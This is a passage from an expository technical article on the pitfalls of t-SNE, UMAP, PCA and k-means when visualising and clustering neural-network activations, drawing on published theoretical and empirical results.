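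An earlier method, SNE, also used a Gaussian in the plane. It had to place many moderately distant points too far away, and each of them exerted a small pull. Van der Maaten and Hinton explain that these pulls together squeezed the points into the middle of the plot and closed the gaps between natural clusters.

The heavy tail lets dots be far apart without their affinity becoming too small. To give a pair of dots 1% of the affinity of two dots at the same position, SNE would place them 2.1 units apart and t-SNE 9.9. For 0.01%, the distances are 3.0 and 100. Moderate differences in affinity therefore become large differences in position, which leaves more white space between groups. *Heavy-Tailed Kernels Reveal a Finer Cluster Structure in T-SNE Visualisations* finds that even heavier tails can bring out finer clusters that standard t-SNE doesn't show. The amount of white space in a plot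 thus depends partly on which curve the software uses.

### Why separating neighbours costs more than joining strangers

To measure how badly a layout fits, t-SNE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

It is zero when every q equals its p. Each logarithm is multiplied by p, so pairs that are neighbours in the data influence it most.

Suppose there are three points K, L and M, where L is a neighbour of both others but K and M are far apart. The pairs KL and LM each have 49.5% of the total affinity, and KM has 1%. A layout that wrongly makes K and M as close as the other two pairs gives each pair a third of the total, and the divergence is 0.36. A layout that moves M far from both K and L, giving KL 98% and the other pairs 1% each, has a divergence of 1.59. In this example, separating the neighbours L and M produces a divergence more than four times as large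 as placing the distant points K and M close together.

Placing strangers close together still raises the loss, though only modestly, because the q values sum to 1 and any share that KM gets is taken from the real neighbours. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) describes the asymmetry as part of the design, since t-SNE aims to preserve nearest neighbours while allowing distortion at larger scales.

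### Attraction and repulsion

There is no formula for the best layout, so t-SNE starts from some arrangement of dots and improves it in small steps. In each step, gradient descent moves dot yᵢ by

h Σⱼ pᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yⱼ − yᵢ) − h Σⱼ qᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yⱼ − yᵢ)

where h is the learning rate, with a constant factor of 4 absorbed into it. The first sum pulls the dot towards its neighbours in the data. The second pushes it away from every other dot, whether or not the two are neighbours. The activations enter only through the pull, and the push depends entirely on the current layout.

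At a large distance d, the pull between neighbours weakens roughly as 1/d and the push as 1/d³. So if two halves of a group drift apart early on, the pull between them can exceed the push and bring them back together. Van der Maaten and Hinton count this as a major advantage over SNE, but the halves don't always rejoin, because other dots may be in the way.

### The starting layout

Van der Maaten and Hinton start by placing the dots randomly around the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.01. While the dots are this close together, groups can easily pass through one another. Once the dots spread out, groups can no longer do this, and the arrangement may get stuck in a local optimum, as k-means can.

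In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) ran t-SNE on 2,000 points along a straight line, with a perplexity of 5. From a random start, the line came out twisted and broken into many pieces. Starting from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the two directions in which it varies most, kept more of the line in order but still broke it. The breaks were in different places in the two plots, so at least their positions don't reflect the data.

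The random start nevertheless scored slightly better, with an energy of −5.482 compared with −5.476 (the energy is the divergence up to a constant, so lower is better). A lower final cost therefore doesn't prove that a picture is more faithful. An unbroken line at its original size scored only −1.123, mostly because it was too small. If the points are evenly spaced, stretching the line by a factor of about 500 would lower its energy to roughly −5.8 by the same formulas. The search seems to be at fault, since gradient descent missed a straight line that would have fitted the objective better than either t-SNE result.

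The starting layout can also change the result for the same data and settings. Haridas and Murray ran t-SNE on a square grid of 400 points from nine random starts, and in two of them the grid twisted into two well-separated pieces.

### Early exaggeration and the learning rate

t-SNE multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a factor α during the first steps to help groups form before the layout gets stuck. Van der Maaten and Hinton used α = 4 for 50 steps. According to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), modern software uses α = 12 for 250 steps by default. This early exaggeration strengthens the pull and leaves the push unchanged. Neighbours therefore gather into tight groups with empty space between them, and whole groups can then move around.

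In the first steps, the dots are so close together that every w is almost 1, and the push is weak compared with the exaggerated pull. A point's affinities sum to about 1/n, so each step moves its dot a fraction αh/n of the way towards the weighted average of its neighbours. With α = 12, h = 200 and 10,000 points, the fraction is 24%. With a million points it is 0.24%, so 250 steps may not be enough to form the groups.

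Small samples have the opposite problem. For 500 points, such as the centroids in the 2017 speech study, αh/n is 4.8, so a dot would move far past its neighbours' average. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, show that groups stop shrinking in an orderly way once αh is about as large as n. The dots can then scatter until the growing distances weaken the forces. Software differs in how it sets the learning rate, so a plot of a few hundred points should come with the value used.

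Repeatedly moving points towards the average of their neighbours resembles spectral clustering, which finds groups from a graph that links similar points. In *Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, Cai and Ma (2022) proved that early exaggeration becomes equivalent to a standard computation on such a graph as the data grows. Because of this resemblance, Linderman and Steinerberger caution against using spectral clustering and t-SNE to verify each other. K-means is less closely related to t-SNE, but both start from the same distances when run on the same activations. Their agreement therefore isn't independent evidence either.

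When exaggeration ends, the push becomes relatively stronger and the groups expand before the layout settles. If the run stops too soon, the groups can look like thin strings or single dots. Turning exaggeration back on near the end makes the groups contract again. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) did this with α = 12 for the last 250 of 1,000 steps on a million images of digits. The clusters became easier to tell apart because of the setting, since the images were the same.

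### Size, distance and noise

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), published in the online journal Distill, gives interactive demonstrations of t-SNE on data whose true shape is known. One demonstration uses two round clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other. In the t-SNE plots, they look about the same size.

This follows from how perplexity sets the widths σᵢ. If a cluster is ten times as wide as another but otherwise identical, its points get a σ ten times as large, and the factor cancels in ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ². As long as all the relevant neighbours are in the same cluster, the two clusters get identical weights, so the plot can't show which was wider or denser. A compact patch for one phone in a plot of speech activations therefore doesn't show that the network represents that phone more consistently than others. To compare spread, researchers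 have to measure distances between the activations.

Distances between clusters are not much more reliable. Wattenberg and colleagues generated three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, the clusters looked equally far apart. A perplexity of 50 showed the relative distances well, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried worked.

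This happens because the Gaussian curve falls so quickly with distance. A point 10 widths away has a numerator of e^−50 and one 50 widths away has e^−1250. Both are practically zero, so the affinities hardly record which of two distant clusters is farther. The clusters' positions in the plot then depend mainly on the push between dots and on where the clusters happened to start. In the 2017 plots, two neighbouring groups of centroids might be similar phones, but the gap between them can't show how similar.

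Wattenberg and colleagues also plotted pure noise, 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot appeared to show dramatic clusters. A low perplexity gives each point's nearest neighbours nearly all the weight, even if they are barely nearer than the rest. In this cloud, the nearest point is typically only about a fifth closer than an average one. At a perplexity of 30, the clusters were gone and the points were spread suspiciously evenly. Wattenberg and colleagues consider this even spread fairly accurate, because points in a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud are roughly equally far apart.

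### When separate clusters are guaranteed to appear

t-SNE can still find groups despite these distortions. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it to plot 6,000 handwritten digits and got an almost perfect separation of the ten classes without using the labels to place the dots. Two theoretical results explain part of this success.

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that the dots of a well-separated cluster shrink exponentially fast into a small ball during early exaggeration. They make three assumptions:

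- **Affinities.** Every pair of points within a cluster has an affinity of at least 1/(10n × cluster size), about a tenth of what it would be if each point shared its weight equally within its cluster. For a small final ball, affinities with other clusters must also be close to zero.
- **Settings.** The product of α, h and a point's total affinity with its own cluster lies between 0.01 and 0.9. Choosing α ≈ n/10 and h ≈ 1 satisfies this.
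- **Start.** All dots begin within 0.01 of the origin in each coordinate.

The condition on affinities is hard to meet for large clusters. At a perplexity of 30, a point in a cluster of 1,000 may have almost no affinity with most of the other members. The theorem also allows two clusters to shrink into the same place. Linderman and Steinerberger argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start, but don't prove it.

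Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters do stay apart, under somewhat different assumptions. Each cluster must be roughly spherical, meaning that no two of its points are much closer together than is typical for the cluster. Squared distances between clusters must exceed the typical squared distance within them by a factor of 1 + γ log n, and a smaller γ requires rounder clusters. Each cluster must also be at least a tenth of the average size. Then, with at least 99% probability over random starts, each dot ends up at least twice as far from any dot in another cluster as from any dot in its own.

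The required separation can be surprisingly small when the data has many dimensions. For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a typical point is √d from its centre. In 10,000 dimensions, these distances are about 10 and 100. PCA or a random projection would often merge such clusters, so t-SNE has an advantage here.

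Both proofs use much stronger exaggeration than researchers do. For 10,000 points, Linderman and Steinerberger suggest an α of about 1,000, compared with the usual 12. They point out that, in their theorem, a learning rate of 200 makes up for the difference up to roughly 20,000 points. Arora and colleagues set h = 1 and need α to be far above k²√n log n and far below n, where k is the number of clusters. For two clusters and 10,000 points, those limits are about 3,700 and 10,000. With ten clusters, it takes more than two million points for the lower limit to fall below the upper one. Their theorem describes what happens as n grows very large, so it can't be used to certify an ordinary plot.

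The guarantees also ensure only that well-separated clusters in the data will appear in the plot, not that every cluster in a plot is real. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives examples of both false and missing clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger infer the number of clusters in the data from the number in a strongly exaggerated plot, but only after assuming that the data is clustered.

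Finally, both proofs cover only the exaggeration phase, and the layout can change considerably afterwards. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, tested this on 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a 20-dimensional sphere, using standard settings except for a longer exaggeration phase. The final plot showed the caps as separate clusters, as the theory would suggest. Within each cluster, however, dots that were close together often represented points that were not, so the plot was uninformative about how the points were arranged within each cap.

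## When t-SNE shows false groups or hides true ones

Researchers usually want to infer from groups in a t-SNE plot that the activations are clustered, but the guarantees for well-separated clusters don't justify that inference. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved that data with strong clusters and data with barely any can produce exactly the same plot.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

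The proof uses a simple property of the neighbour weights. Suppose the squared distance between every two points grows by the same constant C. In the weight that xᵢ gives to xⱼ, the numerator becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The numerator and every term in the denominator gain the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels and the weight stays the same. This holds for any σᵢ, so the search for the σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity finds the same value. Once the run has begun, the activations affect the layout only through these weights, so t-SNE draws the same plot from the same starting layout.

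Data with such distances always exists. We can build it by giving each point an extra dimension of its own, in which that point has the value √(C/2) and all others have 0. Any two points then differ in two of the new dimensions, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between groups, and C is 100.

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
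| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 4 | 104 |
| Between-group distance / within-group distance | 2 | 1.015 |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.015 |

In the original data, points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. After the change, they are only 1.5% farther apart than points in the same group. The plot is still identical because the weights depend only on the difference between the squared distances, which is 3 in both cases.

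Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the plot either, because every σᵢ scales by the same factor. Bergam and colleagues combined the two operations to prove that, at any perplexity, one can reduce the silhouette score of any clustered data to any fraction of its original value without changing the set of layouts t-SNE can settle on. When they altered a genomics dataset of 2,638 cells this way, the distances became almost equal, but the plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original. The white space between groups in a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't show how strongly the activations are clustered.

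The groups in such a plot have some basis in the data. Adding a constant keeps all distances in the same order, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. In the construction with extra dimensions, a probe can also still use the original coordinates. But the plot doesn't show how little the grouping contributes to the distances between points.

### K-means ignores the same constant

Adding a constant to all squared distances also leaves the best k-means clusters unchanged. The squared distances from a cluster's m members to their centroid add up to the sum of squared distances over all pairs of members, divided by m. A cluster has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so adding C to each pair raises the cluster's contribution to the k-means objective E by C(m − 1)/2. Over k clusters that together hold n points, E rises by

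C(n − k)/2

This amount doesn't depend on which points share a cluster, so for a fixed k, the same clustering still has the smallest E.

The difference does show up in the values of E. With two groups of 50 points and the distances in the table, E is 124.5 for one cluster and 49 for two, a drop of 61%. After the change, E is 5,074.5 for one cluster and 4,949 for two, a drop of 2.5%. Researchers who report this percentage give readers some idea of how strong the clusters are, which readers can't get from the cluster names or the plot.

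Adding the same amount to every squared distance between points doesn't change the best division, but Lloyd's algorithm may then fail to find it. With two groups of 20 points, the algorithm moves a single misplaced point back to its own group in the original data. When every squared distance is 100 larger, it leaves the point in the wrong group because, as Lederman and colleagues identified, a point pulls the centroid of its assigned cluster towards itself.

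Both k-means and t-SNE ignore a constant added to every squared distance between points. Researchers are often reassured when k-means clusters form tidy patches in a t-SNE plot, but this agreement is not independent evidence of strong separation. Distances between centroids don't show how well the clusters separate either, because averaging the m members of each cluster shrinks the constant from C to C/m. For clusters of 215 frames, the average size in the 2017 speech study, an added 100 would shrink to less than 0.5. Researchers who want to know how well two phones separate should therefore measure distances between individual frames.

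### When all points are about equally far apart

Scaling the squared distances in any dataset and adding a constant can make its points almost equally far apart without changing the t-SNE plot. In the example, multiplying by 0.0025 and adding 1 gives squared distances of 1.0025 within groups and 1.01 between them. Every layout t-SNE can settle on could therefore also come from data whose points are almost equally far apart.

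Tiny changes to nearly equidistant data can therefore produce completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at exactly equal distances. By changing the distances slightly, they obtained very different plots from datasets whose squared distances differed by no more than about 1%. They chose these changes deliberately, so the result does not show that random errors of the same size would usually have this effect.

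Activations with many dimensions can come close to this condition. In the earlier example of two round groups in 1,000 dimensions, squared distances average about 2,000 within a group and 2,100 between groups. The 2,000 they share doesn't affect the t-SNE plot, but the random variation around these averages does. Its standard deviation is about 90, almost as large as the difference of 100 between the averages.

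### One point that erases two clusters

In another test, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two round clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. The same happened with samples of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

The added point does so much damage because it is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. If the clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, two points in the same cluster are typically 63 apart, but each is about 45 from the added point at the centre. By a rough calculation, at a perplexity of 30 each of the 400 points gives about half its weight to the added point. That leaves much less for the members of its own cluster, and σᵢ has to grow to keep the perplexity at 30, which blurs the difference between the clusters.

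Researchers could create a similar problem by accident if they ran t-SNE on activations and k-means centroids together. In high-dimensional space, a centroid can be closer to each member of its cluster than the members are to one another. t-SNE would then give the centroids a large share of the weight, which might make the clusters look tighter. It is safer to run t-SNE on the activations alone and then mark the member nearest to each centroid. Belinkov and Glass avoided the problem by plotting only centroids.

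### Outliers that look ordinary

A t-SNE plot can't show how extreme an outlier is. Bergam and colleagues measured an outlier's extremity as the width of the empty strip between one point and all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). This ratio can be arbitrarily large in the original data. They proved that it can't exceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE plot of many points, and in their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2.

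t-SNE makes each point's weights sum to 1, so even an extreme outlier has a total affinity of at least 1/(2n) with the other points, where n is the number of points, and this pulls its dot towards theirs. In a test on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, although the frauds were outliers in the original data.

Bergam and colleagues compared the effects of adding central points and outliers to a t-SNE plot of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Each article was represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 central points, each the average of a k-means centroid and the mean of ten random articles. This could halve the silhouette score of the articles in the plot, with the topics as clusters. When they added 1,100 outliers instead, the topic groups remained as clear as before.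 A reader couldn't have told from that plot that a third of its points had vectors far from those of all the articles.

In language models, tokens with massive activations can be extreme outliers, but t-SNE may draw them at the edge of an ordinary group. A histogram of each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour would show these outliers more reliably than the plot.

### Clusters that t-SNE misses

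t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that are in the data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present five examples, from 58,000 points with 9 numbers each to 11 million points with 28. In all five, strong neighbour links mostly joined points from the same cluster. But the plots showed either a large number of small fragments or a single ball, even after ten times the usual number of steps.

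A learning rate that is too low for so many points might explain some of these failures. But on the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues also tried a version of t-SNE that sets the learning rate automatically, and it didn't reveal the clusters either. The clusters also stayed hidden with perplexities from 10 to 150 and with different tails for the curve that converts distances in the plane into similarities.

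Yang and colleagues compared t-SNE with a method called Stochastic Cluster Embedding, and their results suggest that the t-SNE objective itself causes the fragmentation. Stochastic Cluster Embedding produced layouts with clear clusters for all three datasets, but these layouts scored worse on the t-SNE objective than the fragmented ones did. This is plausible because t-SNE matches each point to only about 30 neighbours, so a point has little direct influence on whether thousands of others stay together.

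It is less certain that all five datasets contain clusters separated by gaps. Yang and colleagues sorted the points by cluster label and checked whether strong links were concentrated within clusters. The evenly filled line from earlier has no gap, but it would pass this test if its lower half were labelled A and its upper half B, because only the few points near the middle have neighbours in the other half. Some of the gaps missing from the t-SNE plots may therefore not exist in the data either.

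*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* proposes a way to tell whether the neighbour weights or the layout caused clusters to be missing from a t-SNE plot. It computes two scores from the weights before t-SNE produces the layout. Precision is the share of a point's neighbour weight that goes to points with the same label. The less strict version of recall is high if chains of same-label neighbours connect the point to the rest of its class. If both scores are high but the plot splits the class, the layout caused the split.

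Precision and recall also explain some false groups. In a test with three clear clusters of 50 points, a perplexity of 2 gave perfect precision but very low recall, and t-SNE broke each cluster into many small groups. At a perplexity of 5, both scores were perfect. At 149, precision fell to 0.37, little better than the 0.33 expected by chance, and the clusters were no longer distinct.

Real data may have no perplexity that works for every class. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* reports such a case for 19,029 nerve fibres from eight bundles in the brain. The default perplexity of 30 split bundles into several groups each. An automatic search selected 606, but one large bundle needed about 1,331 to be fully connected. At still higher values, three other bundles were no longer separate. The search uses the labels to choose the perplexity, so a plot made this way is weak evidence that the labels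 form natural groups.

### The best layout and the one t-SNE finds

Better optimisation would not necessarily make t-SNE plots more faithful. Li and Mossel studied the global optimum, the layout with the lowest divergence. If all activations are equally far apart, every pair has the same affinity. Placing all the dots at one point also gives every pair the same affinity, so the divergence is zero. With more than three points, no other layout in a plane achieves this, because at most three dots can be equally far apart. Placing all the dots at one point is also optimal for any data if the perplexity is at least n − 1, since all the weights are then equal.

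Li and Mossel proved a similar result for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant. With high probability, the best layout puts almost all the dots in a tiny ball. The theorem assumes the same fixed σ for every point, whereas ordinary t-SNE at a perplexity of 30 makes σ small enough that minor differences in distance matter.

The algorithm also tends to stop at a local optimum rather than the global one. When Li and Mossel ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions, the points in the plot drew together during early exaggeration, then spread out again. In 100,000 dimensions, the final layout was also smaller. Readers would rarely notice the difference in size because plotting software stretches the layout to fill the page.

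Li and Mossel consider whether t-SNE sometimes works because its search stops at a good local optimum instead of reaching a bad global one, but their experiments mainly support other explanations. For Haridas and Murray's straight line, by contrast, a better search would have improved the picture.

### PCA and UMAP on the same data

Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change the directions that PCA finds, but it changes the share of the variance that each direction explains. In the example with two groups of 50 points, the first direction explains 61% of the variance in the original data and 2.5% after the change. Researchers often print this percentage on the axes of a PCA plot, but t-SNE has no such number.

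PCA also handled outliers and the added central point better than t-SNE in tests by Bergam and colleagues. It kept most of the fraudulent transactions separate from the ordinary ones, and the two clusters remained visible after the researchers added the point at the mean. However, many outliers together can dominate a PCA plot because they account for much of the variance.

PCA often does worse than t-SNE when there are many clusters. Li and Mossel generated ten clusters of 100 points, with centres all the same distance apart. t-SNE separated the clusters but PCA did not, because ten equally distant centres need nine dimensions and a PCA plot shows only two. PCA could have the same problem with a layer that separates 60 phones in many different directions.

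UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a popular method from 2018, builds its plot from a network of near neighbours, as t-SNE does, and has many of the same weaknesses. When Bergam and colleagues ran it on the altered cell data, the clusters changed position but looked just as distinct. It was also unstable on nearly equidistant points. A single central point disrupted the plot less than in t-SNE, but UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters instead of at their edges.

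UMAP can also split a class by chance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* reports a run on the brain fibres in which one bundle cut another in two, although chains of neighbours connected all the fibres in the divided bundle. A second run with the same settings kept that bundle together.

### Noise removal and exploratory use

t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can be an advantage because random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to each one. If each of m dimensions has independent noise with variance s², the squared distance between two points grows by about 2ms². For 10,000 dimensions and a variance of 0.005, the increase is about 100, with a standard deviation of only 1.4. If squared distances were 1 within two groups and 4 between them, the noise would raise them to about 101 and 104, and t-SNE could still show the groups.

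Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. They plotted two round clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the plots looked much the same throughout, even though the distances between points became more equal as the number of dimensions grew. Removing the noise helps a researcher who only wants to know whether two groups exist. But it also removes the evidence that could refute a claim that the grouping accounts for most of the variation in a layer.

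A related dispute began in biology, where researchers use t-SNE and UMAP to plot the gene activity of single cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argued that both methods are unreliable even for exploring data. Bergam and colleagues report that Chari and Pachter documented high distortion in such plots, including misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters. Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that this criticism relied on unsuitable measures of quality. They argued that the plots preserve enough of the neighbourhoods and classes to be useful, even though they don't preserve distances. A 2025 review by de Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak, also supports using the plots for exploration.

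Some critics also accept exploratory use. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data but warns that it easily misleads people who don't understand how it works. The defence of exploration is convincing because a researcher who spots a possible group can then test it in the original data. It doesn't apply to a published plot used as the main evidence that a layer separates its classes.

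### How researchers use the plots

Published work often uses these plots for tasks they don't suit. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and sorted the uses of such plots into seven tasks. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters, or how well labelled classes separate.

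Researchers usually plot hidden activations coloured by label for the last of these purposes. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers commonly judge class separation from such plots when explaining how a trained model distinguishes classes. The results on fraud and news articles make their approval of t-SNE for finding outliers harder to accept. The plots may help to spot points between groups, but not points far from all others.

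Jeon and colleagues found no stated reason for the choice of method in 44% of the papers. They also interviewed 12 researchers who often use such plots, several of whom regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Jeon and colleagues blame a lack of knowledge about the methods and conclude that warnings in academic papers have done little to help.

Cashman and colleagues found similar habits in other sciences. Of the 71 papers they surveyed, 46 (65%) compared clusters in a plot. Most of the papers used PCA, which distorts distances less than t-SNE does, so this figure is not a rate of misuse. Many papers also treated visible separation as confirmation that their measurements could distinguish known groups. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier to test this, since it can use all of the dimensions.

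Misleading gaps can also matter outside research. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) describes a UMAP plot from a project to sequence the genomes of a million people in the United States. The plot coloured participants by self-reported race and appeared to show distinct clusters. Critics objected that it falsely suggested that biology determines race.

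### Ensembles of plots

A single plot doesn't show how much the layout varies between runs, so Nylund and colleagues recommend making many plots of the same data (an ensemble). They rotate, shift and scale the plots to match one another as closely as possible, then take each point's median position. Colours or ellipses can show how far each point moves between runs.

In tests of UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs each, stability varied widely. For one dataset made of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters changed between runs, so two analysts using identical settings could have reached different conclusions.

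A plot can also be wrong even when it barely changes between runs. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a single round cloud in three dimensions. The median of the runs was almost identical to one run, and all of them showed dense and sparse areas that came from random noise in the sample. They did not test t-SNE this way, but the same could happen with it. Repeating a t-SNE run that starts from PCA may reveal very little, because every run uses the same data and the same starting layout.

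To detect false patterns, Nylund and colleagues change the data slightly before each run by adding noise or leaving out some points. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on standard measures of plot quality. More noise, or leaving out points, made local neighbourhoods less accurate but often improved the overall arrangement. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) extend the plot to activations that were not in the original data, which lets them check whether a small change to one activation makes its dot jump.

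An ensemble with added noise tests whether groups are reliable, but it is a poor measure of how strongly they are separated. Independent noise in many dimensions mostly adds a constant to the squared distances, and that constant does not affect t-SNE. Groups that still appear after noise is added have reliable neighbours, but the distances between them may be only 1% or 2% larger than the distances within them.

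## How the number of points changes clusters and plots

K-means and t-SNE can give different groups for a small and a large sample of the same activations, even if both samples are representative. The cluster count and the perplexity are fixed numbers, so their effect depends on the number of points.

### The same perplexity on small and large samples

A t-SNE perplexity of 30 gives each point roughly 30 neighbours. A random sample of 500 speech frames would contain about 36 "s" frames, and 30 neighbours would cover most of them. The development set that Belinkov and Glass used has about 7,800 "s" frames, and 30 neighbours cover 0.4% of those. t-SNE could therefore draw "s" as one group in the small sample and as many fragments in the large one.

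This also explains why, for the three clusters in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a perplexity of 50 showed the relative distances between clusters when each had 50 points but not when each had 200. The perplexity was a third of the total number of points in the first case and a twelfth in the second. With 200 points per cluster, raising the perplexity to 200, again a third of the total, restores the distances.

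*Tuning the perplexity for and computing sampling-based t-SNE embeddings* (Skrodzki, Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues, 2023) explains why perplexity should grow in proportion to the sample size. If a point has 300 neighbours within some distance, a random tenth of the data will contain about 30 of them. A perplexity of 300 on the full data therefore covers about the same neighbourhood as a perplexity of 30 on the sample.

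They tested this on 70,000 images of handwritten digits. A perplexity of 100 on a tenth of the images gave much the same plot as a perplexity of 1,000 on all of them. They compared the plots by eye, and the shared PCA starting layout probably made the plots look more alike. *Navigating Perplexity* (2023), by the same group, reports that quantitative tests also support the proportional rule.

A common rule of thumb sets perplexity to 1% of the number of points. Skrodzki and colleagues also mention a rule that gives about 2%.

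| Points | Share covered by perplexity 30 | Perplexity under the 1% rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 6% | 5 |
| 25,469 | 0.12% | 255 |
| 107,620 | 0.03% | 1,076 |

The 1% rule works badly at both ends of this table. For 500 points it gives a perplexity of 5, which is low enough to risk false clusters, so staying near the usual 30 is safer. For 107,620 points it gives 1,076, and if a phone has only 200 frames, most of their neighbour weight would then fall on frames of other phones. Multiscale t-SNE, which uses several perplexities at once, is one compromise. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) describes it as combining the local quality of t-SNE with a better overall layout.

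Liu and colleagues suggest choosing perplexity from the data instead of a formula, using their scores for how abruptly dots jump. In two sets of mouse cells, the average of the top 5% of scores fell quickly as perplexity rose and then levelled off. They recommend a perplexity near the point where this average levels off, because plots at lower values had many spurious subclusters.

If perplexity stays fixed, a t-SNE plot doesn't converge to a final layout as the sample grows. Murray and Pickarski (2024), in *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE*, proved that an averaged version of the t-SNE objective has no stable limit when neighbourhoods shrink as the sample grows, as they do at fixed perplexity. They expect the same of the original objective. In a smooth layout, points from a tiny neighbourhood land in almost the same place, so attraction has almost no effect and repulsion keeps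 expanding the layout. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (2024) reaches the compatible conclusion that neighbourhood widths settle only if perplexity grows in proportion to the sample.

Neighbourhoods shrink more slowly as points are added if the data varies in many directions. At a fixed perplexity, their widths fall roughly as n^(−1/d) for n points that fill d dimensions. Going from 500 to 100,000 points narrows them by a factor of 14 in two dimensions but only 1.7 in ten.

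### Plotting centroids instead of points

The sample for t-SNE is the 500 centroids that Belinkov and Glass plotted, so a perplexity of 30 would cover 6% of it.

Such a plot can make common phones look better separated than rare ones. If k-means gave each phone clusters in proportion to its frames, "s" would be the majority label of about 36 centroids, and a phone with 1% of the frames would be the majority label of five. All 30 neighbours of an "s" centroid could then be other "s" centroids. A centroid of the rarer phone has only four others with its label, so about 26 of its neighbours would have to come from other phones. The plot could therefore isolate "s" and scatter the rarer phone even if the layer separated both equally well.

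When k-means splits one broad class into several clusters, their centroids can also look like a discovered group. With k = 500, k-means might divide a single cloud of "s" frames into 36 clusters, and the t-SNE plot would show their centroids side by side in the same colour. With k = 50 there would be about four centroids, and with k = 1,000 about 73. The group of "z" centroids in the rnn5 plot suggests that several "z" clusters are close together, but the number of centroids depends on k, and the plot can't show whether those clusters were separate to begin with.

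Plotting only centroids also hides the size and spread of clusters. A cluster of 20 tightly packed frames is drawn as the same dot as a cluster of 2,000 scattered ones. Centroids also understate differences in density. For points along a line, when k is large, a stretch with eight times the density of points has only about twice the density of centroids. Researchers can restore some of this information by scaling each dot to the number of frames in its cluster, or by plotting a random sample of frames alongside the centroids.

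*Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (2025) plots only those centroids from a k = 100 clustering whose ten nearest activations all come from one phone. This is a much stricter test than a 10% majority, but it also removes the centroids that would show where phones overlap. The ten nearest activations might also come from only one or two long sounds.

### Small clusters and repeated evidence

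Majority labels are unreliable when clusters have few points. Suppose 60% of the frames in some region are "s" and 40% are "z". In a cluster of 10 independent frames from that region, "z" would outnumber "s" 17% of the time and equal it 20% of the time. In a cluster of 215 independent frames, "z" would outnumber "s" only about 0.1% of the time.

Small clusters also make centroids noisy. For example, suppose two groups of points in 1,760 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension and centres 10 apart. If each group is divided at random into clusters of 10 points, two centroids from the same group are typically 19 apart, and two from different groups are typically 21 apart. With clusters of 215 points, these distances are 4 and 11, so the two groups are much easier to see.

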